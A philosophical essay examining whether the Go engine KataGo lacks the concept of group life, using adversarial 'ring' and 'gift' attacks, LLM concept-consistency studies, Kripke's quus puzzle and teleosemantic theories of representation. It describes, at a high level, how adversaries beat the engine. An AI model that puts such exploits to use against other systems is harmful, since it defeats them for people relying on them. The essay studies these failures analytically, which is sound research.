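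The distinction between a concept and a set of rules of thumb matters most for the relay. The relay counts routes to liberties, which gives the right number of liberties only when there is one route to each. Breaking a ring changes the number of routes even if every liberty and every group's status stays the same. So the relay is unified and compact, but it is partly sensitive to the wrong thing. If KataGo uses it to count eyes, its judgement of whether groups are alive has the same fault.

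One possible objection is that people are too quick to decide which patterns are the wrong ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that people barely noticed, but a network put them in a different category, such as cat instead of dog. They labelled each picture with its new category and trained a second network on those pictures alone. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person, but the second network still classified about 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with categories such as cat and dog, but that people don't use.

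In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner concluded from this work that such patterns might be real features of the world that science could study, or artefacts of the way neural networks process pictures. Predictive success doesn't show which they are. Either way, we can't call a pattern spurious just because people don't notice it.

This defense is weaker for KataGo than for image classifiers. People decide which pictures count as cats, so it can be questioned whether their way of sorting is the only good one, but the rules of Go determine whether a group can be captured. A high total from the relay is usually a real sign of safety. When KataGo relies on that total for a doomed ring, though, it loses the stones, which is a mistake whether or not we prefer human ways of seeing.

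### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Language models can both define a concept and use it, so researchers can check whether their use matches their definitions. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

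Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly, on a scale from 0 for no mistakes to 1 for chance performance. The average was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

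They argue that exams work for people because someone who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly seldom misunderstands the concept in some strange way. If models misunderstand in ways that people don't, the same questions prove much less. That seems right as a warning about exams, but the results are weaker evidence that the models lack the concepts, because defining something is often easier than doing it. Many people can explain what a sonnet is but would struggle to write one. This explains the rhyme example less well, since the model could recognise the fault when asked. The models tested are also old by now.

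In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a larger set of tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They asked each model for an example of a concept and later asked it whether the example fitted. In one case, Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed several attributes for it, and then denied that it had all of them.

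The study covered 491 concepts in 3,951 trials. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they had to give a valid example and then judge it, but 0.60 when they had to list several. The models sometimes differed widely. When asked for a non-example of the concept, GPT-5 scored 0.91 and Mistral Large scored −0.44.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a standard medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The comparison covers only one collection of mistakes and can't show that consistency causes them. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that a model might score well partly because it tends to answer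 yes when asked to check something. Each model generated its own label for the concept behind a question, so two models may not have been tested on exactly the same concept.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of being right. A system can apply the same faulty standard everywhere, as KataGo seems to do with rings. Judged by consistency, the relay again resembles a concept more than a set of rules of thumb, because judgements that all use the same count will usually agree.

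### Rules of thumb in human experts

Most Go players rely on partial rules, such as "two eyes live", the diagonal check and memorised corner shapes. If relying on such rules meant lacking the concept of group life, most players would lack it.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but think that people, unlike language models, can override them. A person can notice that a rule has failed and look for a simpler principle that covers the exception. In a language model, less reliable mechanisms can outweigh a sound one. In research that Beckmann and Queloz describe, models contained a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but they were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as the claim that all apples are vegetations.

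People make much the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias, even when they have studied logic. The difference may be that people can usually see the mistake when someone points it out, as a club player does with the two-headed dragon.

A system whose rules are only partial can therefore still have a concept if something can correct the rules where they fail. KataGo's search sometimes does this during a game, but the correction doesn't change the network, which will misjudge the same ring in the next game. A person who has understood the ring keeps the better rule for later games.

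### Possession by degrees

Most of these distinctions are matters of degree, which suggests that having a concept might be too. Beckmann and Queloz want to replace the yes-or-no question about understanding with several levels. At the lowest level, a system connects the different appearances of one thing. Above that, it represents facts about the world, and at the highest level it has a principle that ties many facts together. A single model can reach different levels on different tasks.

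Researchers can measure, to some extent, how far a network relies on shared machinery. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Merullo and colleagues, who estimated how much small changes to different weights would increase a model's average error. Changing a weight affects the average more when the weight matters for many inputs. Removing the specialised weights, which matter for only a few inputs, mostly stopped the model from reciting memorised text but left its logical reasoning largely intact. So reliance on shared machinery can be a matter of degree. By this measure, the relay would count as shared machinery because nearly every group on the board would use it.

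A graded view of concepts fits learning better than a yes-or-no view. In the modular addition network, the rotation procedure formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. The network's answers to new sums hardly improved during this time, because it still relied mainly on memorised examples. It would be arbitrary to pick one pass as the moment the network acquired the concept. The same is true of a child learning to add, and perhaps of KataGo during its months of training on rings.

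One problem with the graded view is that it may imply a single scale where there isn't one. The relay is more unified than Llama's rules for subtraction, but Llama's rules may give the right answer over a wider range of the cases that matter to their users. Benson's procedure gives better reasons than the relay but covers far fewer groups. We could describe each system by its position on every line, but there is no obvious way to combine those positions into a single score, such as 60% of a concept for one system and 70% for another.

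It also becomes harder to say what a mistake is about. In Burge's example, the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong because he has the concept of arthritis and misapplies it. If he has the concept only to some degree, his belief might be a false belief about arthritis or a true belief about a broader kind of ailment. The relay raises the same problem because it miscounts liberties on rings but counts routes to liberties correctly everywhere. We can call it mistaken only after deciding what it is supposed to count. KataGo's training gives some reason to choose liberties or eyes, since those help determine which stones survive.

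A yes-or-no answer requires giving one of the lines priority. For group life, the best choice seems to be sensitivity to what makes a group live or die, because a procedure can be unified, compact and consistent while tracking something else. The relay fails on this line, but not completely, because it responds to the right thing on every chain without a loop, and nearly all the chains it encounters are of this kind.

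## Does "lacks the concept" say more than "fails on these positions"?

A sceptic can accept every result about KataGo and still think that talk of concepts adds nothing. Researchers have observed KataGo leaving certain large groups undefended and forecasting a win just before it lost them, but they have not observed a missing concept. The few measurements from inside the network show that some values differ between boards, but not yet what those values are for. On this view, "KataGo lacks the concept of life" only restates a list of failures. Using it to explain the failures would be like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

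The philosophers' disagreement about what concepts are seems to help the sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether that disagreement is only about words, since we could end it by writing "concept₁" for mental representations and "concept₂" for abilities. It replies that we could do the same with any dispute. A creationist and a biologist could agree to talk about "human₁" and "human₂", but they would still disagree about where people came from. This is a good reply when the two sides disagree about more than words. The sceptic challenges us to say what would be different about KataGo if it had the concept.

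One way to meet the challenge is to show that "lacks the concept" predicts something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin judge an explanation by what it lets us predict about circumstances that differ from the actual ones. A list of failures predicts nothing about a position that nobody has tried. The list might still have been the best description available. In the forum thread where Wu set out his hypothesis, another participant pointed out that the adversary could have won with moves that each looked reasonable, without any strategy that a person could identify. But people learned the adversary's strategy and used it on new boards, so some general description of the weakness must be better than a list, though not necessarily "lacks the concept".

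### Four descriptions of the same losses

At least four descriptions fit the games that KataGo lost:

- **The list:** KataGo fails on these positions.
- **The miscount:** its count of liberties, or of eyes, goes wrong on loops.
- **No concept:** it lacks the concept of life.
- **The blind spot:** it has the concept of life, but misapplies it to large rings.

People who write about the engines don't always distinguish these descriptions. Tseng and colleagues say that the engines fail to represent cyclic shapes, but they also suggest that self-play may teach an engine a way of assessing groups that fails on cyclic ones. This second claim is close to the miscount description, though it leaves the mechanism open.

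The table shows what each description would lead us to expect if we knew nothing else about the engines.

| Test | The list | The miscount | No concept | The blind spot | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ring shapes | No prediction | Errors | Errors on some unfamiliar groups | Errors | Errors, which retrained adversaries found |
| A one-stone cut in the ring | No prediction | The error disappears | No prediction | The error disappears | Evaluations of doomed rings changed sharply |
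| Other engines | No prediction | Errors if they count the same way | Errors if they lack the concept too | No prediction | Errors in engines of several designs |
| Retraining on some rings | No prediction for other rings | Other rings improve if training repairs the count | Little improvement on other rings | Clear improvement on other rings | Limited improvement on new kinds of ring |
| Ordinary life-and-death problems | No prediction | Mostly right | Right on familiar kinds | Mostly right | Mostly right when choosing from four moves |
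| The gift attack | No prediction | No prediction | Some errors without rings | No error, since there is no ring | KataGo lost 91% of games at 512 visits |

The miscount description does best on the cut, which is the most specific result in the table. But when Wu proposed the description, he already knew that cutting a ring removed the error and that KataGo solved ordinary problems. Those results helped to produce the description, so they support it less strongly than later results do.

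The later results are mixed. The miscount and blind-spot descriptions both correctly predicted that new rings would cause trouble, but neither clearly predicted that a transformer-based engine would lose rings, and Wu had declined to guess. The gift attack, in which KataGo revives a dead group by giving away two stones, involves no loop.

The retraining result is the hardest to explain as a blind spot, and it fits "lacks the concept" better, because what KataGo's networks learned from some rings carried over so little to others.

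But another participant in the forum thread made a sharper forecast without mentioning the concept of life. He suggested that if a convolutional network couldn't recognise loops in general, it might learn to avoid rings in one corner, and the attacker would then move them to another. The network would learn to avoid those and forget what it had learned about the first corner. The attack on the May 2023 network moved the ring from a corner to the middle of a side. But the victims in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds mostly didn't forget, and went on beating the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from all the earlier rounds. The forecast was partly wrong, and its emphasis on convolutions looks doubtful since the transformer failed too, but it gave researchers specific things to look for.

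Only "lacks the concept" leads us to expect errors about life without rings, so the gift attack, which is such an error, appears to support it. But errors on sekis, corner shapes or false eyes would have fit the description equally well, and it gives no reason to expect the gift in particular. Yetman points out that the most unified explanation of everything is "what happens, happens", which is useless because it rules nothing out. "Lacks the concept" isn't that empty, but it covers rings and gifts together only because it is so unspecific about both.

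### What remains once the count is known

Suppose researchers confirmed that KataGo counts eyes by relay and counts some of them twice on rings. "Lacks the concept" would then add something only if it changed the probability of some further result *E*:

```
P(E | miscount and no concept) ≠ P(E | miscount)
```

For most of the table, "lacks the concept" adds nothing to "fails on these positions". Someone who knows about the miscount can already predict trouble with new rings, the effect of a cut and success on ordinary problems. If every other result could be predicted the same way, the sceptic would be right, at least about KataGo.

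But the miscount description doesn't cover how the network uses the total. If the network uses it sensibly, only the counting is wrong, which is one version of the blind-spot description. Or the total might be one of many loosely connected signs of a good position, with nothing in the network that tracks whether the opponent can capture. A correct count would then help with some rings but not others.

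Correcting the count inside the network would help tell these apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network with the concept would then judge a new ring correctly 90% of the time, and a network without it 30% of the time. Someone who started with even odds would reach odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the concept after one correct judgement, and 27 to 1, or about 96%, after three correct judgements on unrelated kinds of ring. A single failure would then divide the odds by seven, because a failure has a 10% chance with the concept and a 70% chance without it.

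So "lacks the concept" can mean more than "miscounts loops", but the extra claim is about the result of an experiment that apparently nobody has published. The retraining results are a poor substitute because training changes the whole network at once, and it may have taught the network exceptions for particular rings without repairing the count. In that case, new rings would keep causing errors whether or not the rest of the network's judgement was sound.

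### Plus, quus and the weights

A philosophical puzzle suggests that no amount of behaviour can show which rule a system follows. Saul Kripke published it in 1982, drawing on Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, quus:

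```
x quus y = x + y   if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5       otherwise
```

Kripke asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition and not quus, an operation that matches addition on every sum you have ever done but gives 5 for a new one, such as 68 + 57. He is asking about what you meant, not whether arithmetic is correct. Your past answers can't settle it, because they fit both operations.

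We can invent a similar word for Go, where a group is "qualive" if it is alive or forms part of a large ring. Nearly every group in KataGo's early training was either both alive and qualive or neither, so the training games barely distinguished the two. Unlike you with the large sums, KataGo has been tested on cases where the two rules differ, and it often treats dead groups in large rings as safe. "Treats qualive groups as safe" therefore describes its play better than "treats living groups as safe". But many other rules fit its play too, such as one that makes an exception for the kinds of ring it has trained on.

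Access to the weights helps a good deal, because anyone can run KataGo's network on a new board, whereas nobody can look up a person's answers to sums they haven't done yet. The weights determine how the network would evaluate every one of the finitely many boards. They may also reveal a general procedure, as they did for the small network that does modular addition by rotation. If researchers found the relay in KataGo's weights, they could set aside most of the other rules that fit its games.

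Kripke anticipated this kind of reply. People are disposed to make mistakes, so how someone is disposed to answer doesn't show which answer is correct given what they meant. He argued similarly that the same output from a machine can be a fault or a correct result, depending on what its designer wanted it to compute. KataGo's weights can show that it treats a doomed ring as safe, but not, by themselves, whether it is misapplying "alive" or correctly applying "qualive".

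One response is to demand less. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that the norms of language come from its social function, and that rules are models of regularities in behaviour, not their source. KataGo belongs to no community of speakers, but the point about models also applies to it. "Alive" and "qualive" would be two models of how it plays, and we should use whichever predicts better, which a sceptic about concepts could accept.

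Another response is to add a condition that rules out the strange alternatives. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) considers a program that has reversed the list [2, 3] to give [3, 2]. We expect it to turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], but the example also fits a rule that leaves lists of three unchanged. The paper's condition is, roughly, that removing an item before applying the rule should give the same result as removing it afterwards. Removing the 4 first leaves [2, 3], which the program turns into [3, 2]. Reversing the full list and then removing the 4 also gives [3, 2]. The other rule fails the condition because it leaves the full list as [2, 4, 3], and removing the 4 then gives [2, 3].

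Go already provides such a condition. A change to the board that doesn't affect who can capture what can't make a living group dead. "Alive" meets this condition by definition, but "qualive" doesn't, because cutting a doomed ring with one stone can stop the ring being qualive without changing its fate. This gives us a reason to judge KataGo by "alive" rather than "qualive", and by that standard it is often wrong about rings. But this doesn't show that anything in KataGo represents "alive".

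### "Alive" or "alive or ringed"

Suppose researchers found a state in the network that turns on for living groups and doomed rings, and that guides KataGo's play. They would still have to decide what it represents. The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) explains one problem with this theory: fire causes smoke, but smoke has no role in a larger system that would make it represent fire.

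The theory also implies that a representation can never be mistaken. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any good theory of representation has to deal with it. The usual example is someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If a thought is about whatever causes it, this one is about horses or cows on dark nights, so it is true. By the same reasoning, the state in KataGo means "alive or ringed", so it is correct even when the ring is doomed.

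This reading only moves the mistake behind KataGo's losses to a later stage, because the layers that use the state treat it as a near-guarantee that the stones will stay on the board. That inference would be sensible if the state meant "alive" but unsafe if it meant "alive or ringed". *The Concept of Representation in ML* stresses that what a representation does depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. This favours "alive, but misapplied to rings", though it doesn't exclude a vaguer meaning, such as "the owner will probably keep this area".

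Whether "lacks the concept" is true depends on what the state means. If it means "alive", KataGo has at least a representation of life and applies it badly to rings. If it means "alive or ringed", KataGo has a different representation and applies it perfectly. Both readings predict the same moves, the same probe results and the same effects of changing the state. A sceptic can reasonably say that, in this case at least, they differ only in how they describe the state.

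### Can KataGo be wrong about life without the concept?

The claim that KataGo lacks the concept of group life also arguably undermines itself. The evidence for the claim is that KataGo is wrong about whether certain groups are alive. But a system can be wrong about this only if it represents the groups as alive or dead, and a system that does so would seem to have the concept. Similarly, the false belief that Burge's patient had about his thigh was a belief about arthritis.

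A defender of "lacks the concept" can either deny that every representation is a concept, as people who reserve concepts for deliberate thought do, or describe the mistake differently. I think the second response suits KataGo better.

KataGo's value head was trained to forecast the winner, and it forecast a win in games that it lost. It can be wrong about winning without having any state that represents life, just as a barometer can be wrong about tomorrow's rain without having the concept of rain. But a defender who gives this reply must also stop saying that KataGo "thinks its ring is alive".

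Defenders of the blind-spot description can answer that training gives KataGo's states more meaning than a barometer's. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which is whatever explains why a selection process, such as evolution in animals, kept it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this to language models, whose training changes their weights to reduce error, and takes a set of weights to get its function from its role in reducing that error. Beckmann and Queloz cite a similar argument by Mollo and Millière, and mention a less demanding view that requires only that other people can assess an application of a concept as correct or incorrect.

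KataGo is a good candidate for this approach. Its training rewarded accurate forecasts of the winner and of who would own each point at the end, and both depend on which groups survive. A state that helped because it tracked survival would have the function of tracking survival. If it turned on for a doomed ring, it would be in error but still have that function, just as a heart that beats irregularly still has the function of pumping blood. On this theory, a state's function also depends on the normal conditions under which selection took place. Those included almost no doomed rings, so errors on rings needn't change the function.

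This is a strong reply to "alive or ringed", because training never rewarded KataGo for treating a doomed ring as safe. It is a weaker reply to "has two eyes, counted by relay", which earned almost exactly the same rewards as "alive". Frogs present a similar case. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which helped its ancestors because most of those things were flies. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the frog represents flies, food or small dark things.

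Different versions of the theory give different answers for KataGo. Karen Neander ties the content of a perceptual state to the environmental feature that is supposed to cause it. In KataGo, that feature could be the pattern of stones that yields a high count, which would support "lacks the concept". Ruth Millikan emphasizes what had to be true for the state to be useful. A high count was useful because the group survived, which supports the blind-spot description.

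Functions also depend on history, as Donald Davidson's Swampman illustrates. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a man. The copy behaves as he would, but on a teleosemantic theory its states represent nothing, because no process selected them. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce KataGo's weights, the resulting engine would lose all the same rings but would never be wrong about life, because its states would represent nothing. On this theory, "lacks the concept" does mean more than "fails on these positions", but some of what it adds is about how the network came to exist, which doesn't affect how a network with the same weights plays.

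### The same failures from a table

The sceptic's deflationary view has held up fairly well so far, but Block's lookup-table machine shows where it goes too far. If a table stored the outputs of KataGo's network for every possible input, mistakes included, and was combined with the same search, it would play exactly like KataGo and lose the same rings to the same adversaries.

The network and the table would still respond differently to internal changes. If a programmer corrected the table's entry for one doomed ring, its entries for all other rings would stay the same, whereas changing one weight in the network affects a great many positions. When KataGo trained on rings, its predictions for many of them rose and fell together. The difference between the network and the table is therefore real, and some evidence about it already exists.

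Yetman contrasts representation with table look-up and uses an example from Shea to show why the difference matters for explanation. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and under many conditions. We can explain all its routes by saying that it represents where the feeder is and wants to get there, but if we describe only the activity of its nerves and muscles, we need a different explanation for each route. Similarly, a list of failed positions, even if every entry is accurate, leaves us needing a separate explanation for each failure.

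"Lacks the concept" therefore doesn't mean the same thing as "fails on these positions", since the table and the network fail on the same positions and one might have the concept while the other doesn't. The sceptic can accept this and argue, more modestly, that differences inside the network matter but that we should describe them directly, as a relay or a table, without mentioning concepts.

The best reason to keep the word "concept" is that it lets us compare systems that work differently. A club player, a convolutional network and a transformer probably count eyes differently, so a description of one mechanism may not apply to the others, but "has the concept of life" could be true of all three. However, "large rings were too rare in self-play" explains the engines' shared failure better than "they all lack the concept", because it gives a cause that changing the training games might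 fix.

### Having a capability

A claim about capabilities might keep what is useful in "lacks the concept" and avoid the disputes about meaning. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They count a model as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, and they don't assume that models have intentions.

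The condition about trying excludes lucky successes. Suppose a user tells a language model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding. To detect this, Harding and Sharadin change the question in two ways. A model that is adding should change its answer if the user replaces 23 with 24, but not if the user rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34".

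The account was developed for language models, but its test also applies well to group life in Go. KataGo's network fails both halves of the test. Its evaluation of rings changes after an irrelevant cut, and its evaluation in the gift attack stays the same when the repetition rule changes, even though that change is relevant.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that don't count as attempts at the task and measures success on the rest. If KataGo's forecasts for rings don't count as attempts to judge life, they can't count against its ability to judge life. KataGo does well on the remaining positions so, surprisingly, it would probably pass.

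Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this. They warn against claiming an ability where a model tries on only a narrow range of cases, and they also allow for abilities specific to a setting. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can say that it is able to judge life, because rings in danger hardly ever come up, but someone who enters it in an online tournament can't, because any opponent may know the ring attack.

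"Under some set of conditions" is harder to apply in Go. Harding and Sharadin count something as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations. Researchers vary the number of visits between tests, so the model would be KataGo's network and the search would be one of the conditions. Unlimited search would make up for any network, even an untrained one, so an account of KataGo's abilities has to limit the search. The answer for rings may depend on that limit.

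A system can also have a capability without having the corresponding concept. Harding and Sharadin discuss a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has only memorised the vases in the test, his success doesn't show that he can detect forgeries. But if he has memorised every Ming vase, they think it fair to say that he can. By that standard, even a table that correctly marked every group in Go would be able to judge life. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests can't separate capabilities that never differ in behaviour, and that researchers may need to look inside the model. The claim that the networks researchers have attacked cannot reliably judge large rings is well supported, but the claim that they lack the concept of life needs further evidence.

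### Making the claim testable

Anyone who claims that a system "lacks the concept" should specify which system they mean and what having the concept would require. The May 2024 network without search is a different system from the same network with 65,536 visits a move, and results for one may not hold for the other. If having the concept requires an ability, they should give a range of positions and an acceptable error rate. If it requires a representation, they should describe what the missing state would do.

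The claim should also predict failures that the miscount doesn't. Rings and gifts can't serve as new evidence, because people already know about them. A defender of the claim could pick, say, ten other factors that sometimes decide whether a group lives but rarely do in self-play. For each factor, researchers would build pairs of boards that differ in that factor, with the difference changing the group's status in some pairs but not in others. A network that lacks the concept should misjudge many of the ten factors, while one that has the concept but has a blind spot for rings should handle most of them.

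Someone who says the network lacks the concept could predict, for example, that after researchers correct its count of eyes, it will still misjudge at least a third of doomed rings of kinds it hasn't trained on. Someone who says it has a blind spot might predict less than a tenth. A result in between would favour neither side, and would be some reason to think the network has the concept only to a degree.

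Strong amateurs should take the same tests, with enough time to read out the positions. If they failed as often as the network, anyone who claims that the network lacks the concept of life would have to conclude that the amateurs lack it too, or set a different standard.
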